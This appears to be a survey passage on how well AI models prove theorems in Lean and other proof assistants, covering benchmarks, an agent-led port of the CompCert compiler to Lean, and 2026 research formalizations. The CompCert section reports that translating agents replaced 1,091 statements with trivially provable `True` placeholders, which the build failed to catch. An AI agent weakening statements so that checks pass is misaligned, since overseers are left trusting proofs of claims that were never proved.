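Dafny accepts the lemma with an empty proof. The theorem has a short proof by hand, since 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any common divisor of 14n + 3 and 21n + 4 must divide 1. Beside the Dafny version, Bakšys and colleagues print a Lean proof by the AI system Seed-Prover that takes about twenty lines. One model's proof may be much longer than necessary, so this doesn't show how hard the theorem is to prove in Lean. The empty Dafny proof also depends on the researchers' own definition of the greatest common divisor.

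Dafny verified 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%) with an empty proof. Lean's most powerful comparable automatic command, `grind`, solved 79. Both solved 67, Dafny alone solved 28, and `grind` alone solved 12. A problem that one system solves automatically may therefore need a written proof in the other, even though the mathematics is the same.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, solved 153 problems (62.7%) in four attempts, each with up to three corrections after error messages. Dafny can verify 95 of those problems without a model. Opus solved 58 (39%) of the 149 problems that Dafny couldn't verify alone. GPT-OSS 20B scored 43.4% overall but solved only about 11 (7%) of those 149. A comparison with Lean scores should at least report how many problems each system solves without a model.

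Part of Dafny's foundation may also be faulty. The definitions are axioms, which Dafny assumes without proof, and the one for logarithms has three conditions:

- log x > 0 exactly when x > 1
- log x < 0 exactly when 0 < x < 1
- log x = 0 exactly when x = 1

For x = 0 the value cannot be positive, negative or zero, a contradiction. If the released file matches this printed definition, a proof that mentions log 0 can prove anything. Bakšys and colleagues' validator rejects solutions that add axioms, but wouldn't catch this. The damage to the results without a model is limited, because 142 of the 201 empty proofs in the test and validation sets still work without any of the added definitions.

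### Training on two assistants at once

To test for transfer more directly, researchers can train one model on proofs from two assistants and compare it with models trained on one. Thakur, Durrett and Chaudhuri (2025) did this in *ProofWala*, using a small model with 220 million parameters that reads the current goal of a proof and predicts the next command. A search program tries out its suggestions. They trained one version on Lean's Mathlib, another on three Rocq projects, and a third on all of them. The prompts had the same format in both languages and didn't name the assistant.

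The table shows the percentage of theorems proved in five attempts. For category theory, an abstract branch of algebra, the researchers trained the Rocq and joint versions further on a fourth Rocq project.

| Test theorems | Number | One assistant | Lean and Rocq | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean: Mathlib | 991 | 28.25 | 30.58 | 0.018 |
| Rocq: MathComp (algebra) | 536 | 30.15 | 30.52 | 0.355 |
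| Rocq: GeoCoq (geometry) | 505 | 34.46 | 35.84 | 0.135 |
| Rocq: CompCert (a C compiler) | 501 | 20.76 | 21.96 | 0.191 |
| Rocq: category theory | 101 | 45.54 | 53.47 | 0.008 |

Joint training helped everywhere, but only a little in most projects. Thakur and colleagues call the gains on Mathlib and category theory significant. After Holm's correction for five tests, only the category theory gain, which is eight theorems, still has a p-value below 0.05 (0.008 × 5 = 0.04). On miniF2F in Lean, the joint version proved 26.2% of the problems against 25.4%, a difference of two problems.

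The category theory result is still the most interesting, because Mathlib contains a lot of category theory and the three original Rocq projects were about other subjects. For several of the Rocq theorems that only the joint version proved, Thakur and colleagues found a similar Lean theorem in its training data, so the Lean data seems to have helped with Rocq.

Repetition may explain some of the other gains. All versions trained for the same number of steps, so the joint version saw each example about 10 times, while the Lean and Rocq versions saw theirs about 18 and 21 times and had more opportunity to memorize them. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023) found this problem when training models to translate ordinary mathematics into Isabelle and Lean. After 20,000 steps, models trained on one formal language began to get worse on unseen examples, but the joint model did not.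 However, Isabelle accepted 24% of the joint model's miniF2F statements, against 36% from the model trained on Isabelle alone.

### A compiler in six weeks

ITPEval gave models one attempt and no feedback, but agents can run the proof assistant, read its errors and try again for weeks. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to move CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean. CompCert's central theorem guarantees that the machine instructions the compiler produces behave as the C program allows. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years.

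The part they moved has 149,038 lines of Rocq, and the Lean version has 391,963. The agents proved all 4,908 theorems and other facts on the project's list, and the finished compiler runs on Linux. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work, and GPT-6 Astra took over in the final week. A large group of people needed several years for a comparable port of Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. (*Iris in Lean* (2026) gives access to Mathlib as one reason for that port.)

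One researcher directed the agents. In 951 of his 1,071 messages he organized the work, which included deciding when a review was good enough. He reviewed or discussed technical matters in 117 and proposed a technical solution in only three, one of which was a tentative suggestion that the agent corrected. Wang and colleagues classified the messages themselves.

The agents translated definitions and statements before most of the proofs, so that other agents could compare them with the Rocq source. The first audit found 1,091 statements that the translators had replaced with `True`, which Lean accepts with a one-word proof. The build had missed them because it compiled none of the translated files. If the team had gone straight to the proofs, the agents could have "proved" these placeholders instead of the original theorems. Reviewing and repairing the definitions took 59% of the 83.5 billion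 recorded tokens.

A later error, in which a theorem about number formats lost two of its assumptions, came to light only when a proof failed. The agents built a counterexample, which Lean checked, and then restored the assumptions. An agent working on a proof can thus discover a bad translation, but only if the error makes the statement false, because a statement that is too weak is easier to prove.

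Wang and colleagues also tested the Lean compiler against the original. On 18,807 programs, the two produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages, and 202 functions from those programs gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs. These are strong checks of the compiler's behavior, but not of its theorems. The evidence that the Lean theorems mean the same as the Rocq ones comes from audits by agents. In the last audit, 25 of the 166 parts had no accepted result, and the researcher waived the remaining planned checks.

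A translation can be proved to match its original. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) describes how the company Theorem translated 1,276 statements from a textbook. For each one, an AI system also had to prove in Rocq that the Lean version corresponds exactly to the original. It succeeded for 1,237 statements (97%) without help, and the other 39 depended on six difficult pieces that people supplied. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports about two person-days of human effort. But the test favors literal copies over natural Lean, and checking 60,000 lines of Lean took about 720,000 lines of Rocq.

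Wang and colleagues contrast their port with GPT-5.5's 5.2% on library files in ITPEval. The contrast shows that one attempt without feedback is a poor guide to what agents can do. It can't show how much the feedback contributed, because the agents also used a newer model, divided the work among thousands of sessions and had a person to organize it.

The finished port allowed a rare comparison, since the same compiler now existed in both Lean and Rocq. GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours of working time on each version, trying to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness proof intact. Programs compiled with the Lean version ended up 11.7% faster than the original compiler's, compared with 2.3% for the Rocq version. The model completed 106 variants of the compiler in Lean and added three new optimizations with proofs, while in Rocq it completed 40 variants and added no new optimizations.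 The gap is sizeable but may not be due to the language, because each result comes from a single search, some test programs had different inputs in the two languages, and the two compilers were not equally fast at the start.

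## The same problem in words and in a formal proof

The agents that moved CompCert to Lean had a complete formal proof to follow. Most mathematics exists only in words, so a model usually has to find an argument and then write it in a form that a computer can check. A model that can find the argument but can't formalize it fails the Lean version of a problem it can solve in English. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving models the same problems in English and in Lean.

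### Ninety proofs in words, one in Lean

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, the study of limits, continuity and integrals. Level I has 100 undergraduate textbook exercises, and Level II has 100 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts wrote the Lean statements. Three other experts then translated each statement back into words and voted on it, which should catch most statements that don't match the original theorem.

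Three models wrote one proof of each theorem in words and, separately, made 32 attempts at it in Lean. The table shows how many of the 100 theorems in each level they proved:

| Model | Level I, words | Level I, Lean | Level II, words | Level II, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GLM-5.1's averages imply that it proved only one Level I theorem in Lean, succeeding in 2 of 3,200 attempts. GPT-5.5 did best in Lean of the 14 models tested, but it proved only 16% of Level I theorems and 5% of Level II theorems with eight attempts at each.

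GPT-5.5 alone judged the proofs in words, marking each as correct, nearly correct or wrong, and the table counts only the fully correct ones. Pu and colleagues report no check of these marks by human experts. A model judge may miss a subtle gap, or accept a wrong proof because it resembles the standard one.

The marks themselves limit how lenient GPT-5.5 can have been. It accepted 42 of Qwen3's 100 Level II proofs, so even if all 100 were wrong, it accepted no more than 42% of the wrong proofs. Suppose that it was that lenient with GLM-5.1 too and accepted every correct proof. If t of GLM-5.1's 100 Level I proofs were correct, then

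> 90 = t + 0.42 × (100 − t), so t ≈ 83

The same calculation gives 57 for Level II. The true numbers could be lower if GLM-5.1's wrong proofs are more convincing than Qwen3's, but they are very unlikely to be as low as 1 and 0. So the gap is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The models were at a disadvantage in Lean because they saw no error messages and had at most 32,000 tokens for their reasoning and the proof combined, so some attempts may have run out of space.

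### Where the formal proofs fail

Lean rejects a proof if even one name in it is wrong. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B had to prove that a function is harmonic, and it used `HarmonicOn`, which Mathlib doesn't contain, although the right name, `HarmonicOnNhd`, was in the statement it had been given. In another failed proof, DeepSeek-V3.2 called a number λ, as a mathematician might, but Lean reserves that symbol for defining functions.

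In a sample of failures from three models, the most common problems were invented or misused library names and unfinished proofs. In a typical unfinished proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined the right function but wrote `sorry` in place of the hard part, which was showing that the function is continuous.

Some errors that look like trouble with Lean also involve wrong mathematics. Pu and colleagues class one failure of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as a type error, because the model equated a real number with a value from a number system that includes infinity. Correcting the type would not have fixed the proof, because the equation is also false in general. It involved a signed measure, which assigns positive or negative weights to sets, and the model took the total variation of a set to be the absolute value of its weight. If one half of a set has weight 1 and the other half −1, the set's weight is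 0 but its total variation is at least 2.

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) found similar failures on 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields, 298 of them with Lean statements. Some proofs covered only a weaker statement or skipped a case. Others used a command that could not work, such as one for linear arithmetic where the proof needed a divisibility argument. Models also invented plausible-sounding lemma names, or repeated the same rewriting step without getting closer to the goal.

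Two models improved, mostly by fixing syntax, when the researchers returned Lean's error messages to them for up to three rounds. With the syntax fixed, many of the proofs still had gaps in the argument. Codex, an agent that can also search the library, used GPT-5.4 to prove 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had not proved alone. Most of its proofs were short, and only seven built a chain of three or more intermediate results. Tools thus seem to help most when the model already has the main idea.

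Yuan and colleagues also gave models hints in English that named the most useful theorem or strategy. The hints helped two general models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a specialized prover. The specialized models may have learned to continue a certain kind of formal text, so that English advice disrupts them. This is a guess, since the test covered only four models from two families.

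Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, located the difficulty more precisely by splitting proofs into single steps. They took written solutions to 3,015 exercises from Boris Demidovich's analysis textbook and derived 26,116 Lean statements from them, one for each small step. Everything that the solution had established before a step appears as a hypothesis. On a balanced sample of 280 steps and the 280 exercises they came from, eight attempts gave these results:

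| Model | Single steps | Whole exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

The strongest general models can write most single steps in Lean, so knowledge of the language is no longer their main obstacle. Much of the drop in success from single steps to whole exercises comes from failures accumulating across steps. An exercise averages nearly nine steps, and a model that proves each step 87.9% of the time would prove nine independent steps in a row only 31% of the time. On a whole exercise, the model must also find the steps itself and fit everything into 8,192 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length. That limit may be why GLM-5.2 does much better than Goedel-Prover on steps but worse on whole exercises.

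### Writing the proof in words first

If a model proves theorems better in words, it may help to write the proof in words first and then translate it into a formal language. The best-known method for this is Draft, Sketch, and Prove (2023). An easy problem from the 1988 Putnam competition shows how it works. The task is to prove that every product ab of two integers greater than 1 can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive integers.

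1. Draft: a model writes a short proof in words. Take x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. Then (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab.
2. Sketch: a model turns the draft into a Lean proof with one intermediate claim for each step, and puts `sorry` in place of the details.
3. Prove: a search program or a small prover replaces each `sorry` separately.
4. Lean checks the completed proof.

After the second step, the proof might look like this:

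```lean
theorem composite_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 1 < a) (hb : 1 < b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, (0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z) ∧
      x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 = a * b := by
  have h₁ : 0 < a - 1 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 0 < b - 1 := by sorry
  have h₃ : (a - 1) * (b - 1) + (a - 1) * 1
      + (b - 1) * 1 + 1 = a * b := by sorry
  exact ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, ⟨h₁, h₂, by norm_num⟩, h₃⟩
```

The sign ∃ means "there exist", and `have` introduces an intermediate claim. The command `linarith` proves the first two claims, and `ring`, which checks algebraic identities, proves the third. The only inventive part is the choice of x, y and z, which the model made in words.

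Cao and colleagues improved each phase for their system. The draft must be concise because a long one confuses the sketching model. The sketch names the facts that each claim depends on, so the prover has less to search through. If Lean can't read a line of the sketch, the system removes it or replaces it with `sorry` and keeps the rest.

The last phase depends heavily on the proof assistant. The original method used Isabelle and its powerful search tool, Sledgehammer. Two later versions for Lean proved at most 28% and 31% of the problems in miniF2F, fewer than the original did, because Lean's search tool, Aesop, is weaker. A good draft may therefore lead to a complete proof in one proof assistant but not in another.

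Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, measured how much a draft contributes. Three models tried to prove 21 problems from FormalMATH in Lean, once starting from the formal statement and once after writing a proof in words:

| Model | Solved from the formal statement | Solved after a proof in words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 7 |

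Each model gained 14 to 19 percentage points, but that is only three or four problems, too few to be significant. Together the models went from 10 successes to 20, but they all worked on the same problems, and six of the ten extra successes were in differentiation. No model proved any problem on integrals or on sequences and series in either condition.

A draft also does little to prevent unfinished proofs. A leftover `sorry` was the main cause of failure in 19 attempts without a draft and in 23 with one. Pu and colleagues observed that models on their benchmark usually drafted a proof in the reasoning trace anyway, but GLM-5.1 still failed almost every time. After the draft, a model still needs a good sketch and a way to fill in the gaps.

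Zhang and colleagues' full system does this with a chart of intermediate claims, splitting any claim it can't prove into smaller ones. Of 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed, it proved nine in the first pass and a tenth after further splitting. The formal proof of the tenth exposed a flaw in the problem. The benchmark's approximation for an integral rounds an exponent from about 3.9807 to 3.98, which makes the claimed formula false for large values. The system proved the exact formula instead, along with bounds on the rounding error, so strictly speaking it solved a corrected problem.

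### Why the scores are hard to compare

Pu and colleagues asked for a whole proof in both forms. Many comparisons set a Lean proof against a final answer, which is a much more lenient test. MathAdv is an example. One of its problems concerns a random walk that stops when it reaches one of two values. The original asks for a proof of a given formula for the expected stopping time, the direct-answer version asks for the formula, and the multiple-choice version asks which of five results is the most useful for solving it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

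| Model | Lean proof | Direct answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6 | 4.9 | 21.2 |

GPT-5.4 could get the formula right by remembering it or by a faulty argument, and could pick the right theorem without being able to apply it. The sets of problems also differ. All the direct-answer scores are multiples of 1/81, so apparently only 81 problems had a direct-answer version, and they may be easier than the rest. The table therefore can't show how much of GPT-5.4's 54-point gap comes from Lean. Goedel-Prover-SFT is about as good as GPT-5.4 in Lean but solves almost no problems in words, and its multiple-choice score is close to what guessing among five options would give.

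Other differences make the Lean version easier. The random-walk theorem, like much of miniF2F, includes the answer in its statement. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) estimate in *PutnamBench* that about 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and that finding the answer can be the hardest part. Their benchmark lets evaluators supply the answer or make the model find it, and a published score means little unless the evaluators report which they did.

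Automation can also help a model that writes formal proofs. Lean's standard commands proved 11.2% of the steps in ProofGap without a language model, and the earlier comparison with Dafny found that one command proves about a third of miniF2F's test problems. A model that writes in words has no comparable help, but a reader will usually let it justify a step "by a standard theorem", while Lean accepts this only if the theorem is in the library or the model proves it.

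Pu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts in Lean and one in words, so their table understates the gap per attempt. A cleaner comparison would use the same problems, withhold the answer in both forms, allow the same number of attempts, and have human experts grade the proofs in words.

### The strongest systems

Specialized systems that use a lot of computation now solve nearly all the problems in the older formal benchmarks. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, list miniF2F results rising from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in July 2025, when ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems. Since 13 of the original test statements were unprovable, the later systems presumably used corrected versions. Hilbert, which combines a general model that plans in words with a specialized Lean prover, reached 99.2%. On problems that it had to break into parts, it called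 the general model 548 times and the prover 391 times on average.

PutnamBench took longer to solve. When Tsoukalas and colleagues released it in 2024, the methods they tried proved fewer than 1% of the theorems between them. In December 2025, Logical Intelligence reported in *Aleph prover* (2025) that its system had proved 637 of the 672 theorems, and wrote that this essentially settled whether there is a difference between natural language and Lean on this benchmark. In August 2026, the company reported a perfect score of 672 in an updated report, *Aleph prover* (2026).

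The perfect score took an average of about six hours, 924 lines of Lean and $74 per proof, and the most expensive proof cost $1,469. Aleph ran Lean's checker an average of 2,538 times per problem, whereas MA-ProofBench used single attempts. Aleph also found that 28 of the formal statements did not match the English problems. The company's staff checked Aleph's corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them.

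Solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available in words, so a system may remember an argument and only have to translate it. New problems are a better test. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam in Lean, eight of them within the time allowed to students. It is sometimes unclear how independently such systems work. In a discussion of another agent's results, a member of the Lean community (2026) argued that a run is closer to a collaboration if people adjust its settings after studying earlier failures.

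The Lean project's open leaderboard, lean-eval, comes close to measuring the gap directly because it collects hard problems, preferably ones with a published solution in words. Axiom's prover leads with 264 problems solved.

By autumn 2026, the strongest systems were formalizing new research within hours or days of finding it:

| Result | The proof in words | The proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem (OpenAI, September 2026) | 88 hours of work by about 10,000 agents | 17 more hours |
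| Local smoothing conjecture (OpenAI, October 2026) | Found on October 18 | The next day |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, 2026) | Known since the 1990s | 11 days |

The figures for Navier–Stokes and Fermat come from Jiang and colleagues. The 166-page Navier–Stokes proof constructs a fluid flow, driven by a smooth force, whose velocity grows without limit in finite time. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) gives the dates for local smoothing, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. People occasionally gave Anthropic's agents high-level direction on Fermat's theorem. In all three cases, writing the formal proof took much less time than such work used to take mathematicians.

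OpenAI had already published ten results with Lean proofs in the summer. Willison (2026) reports that each cost less than $2,000 in tokens, but that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

The company's much larger October collection is less complete. Jiang and colleagues count 719 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, selected from the output on about 4,000 problems. Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reports that about 45% of the papers came with checkable code, so the correctness of more than half still rested on arguments in words. The 45% isn't a success rate for formalization, because a paper may lack a Lean proof when nobody tried to produce one.

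### What remains of the gap

For a system that can run Lean thousands of times, the gap between proving a problem in words and proving it formally has nearly closed on competition problems and is closing quickly in research. The main remaining difference is the extra cost of formal proofs. In a test called First Proof, GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs in words for ten research problems for $36, about half of Aleph's average cost for one Putnam problem. This comparison is rough because the models and problems differ.

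The cheaper proofs were also less certain to be correct. Jiang and colleagues report that thirty experts reviewed the First Proof submissions from five systems, and seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs passed a threshold that allows minor errors. The best system had nine proofs pass, and the weakest had none. A high score from an automatic judge on proofs written in words may therefore not reflect a model's true mathematical ability, especially on research problems, where there is no standard proof to compare with.

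In mid-2026, general models still had a wide gap between their performance in words and in formal proof when they had to write a whole proof without feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol proved about a fifth of the textbook exercises in ProofGap under a tight length limit. Many open models are much weaker in Lean than in words, and GLM-5.1 is the extreme case. For small specialized provers, Lean scores are weak evidence of what they can do in words.

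Library coverage limits every system, since a problem is hard to state in Lean if Mathlib lacks the definitions. Yuan and colleagues left 23 of their problems without a Lean statement for this reason. Zhang and colleagues tested models on two theorems about numerical methods for differential equations, and Lean accepted 12 of 20 proofs. But the accepted proofs often assumed the deep results of analysis as axioms, so Lean checked only that the theorems followed from those results. Agents can build the missing theory themselves, as the formalization of Fermat's theorem shows, but then the test measures how well they can write a library rather than prove one theorem.
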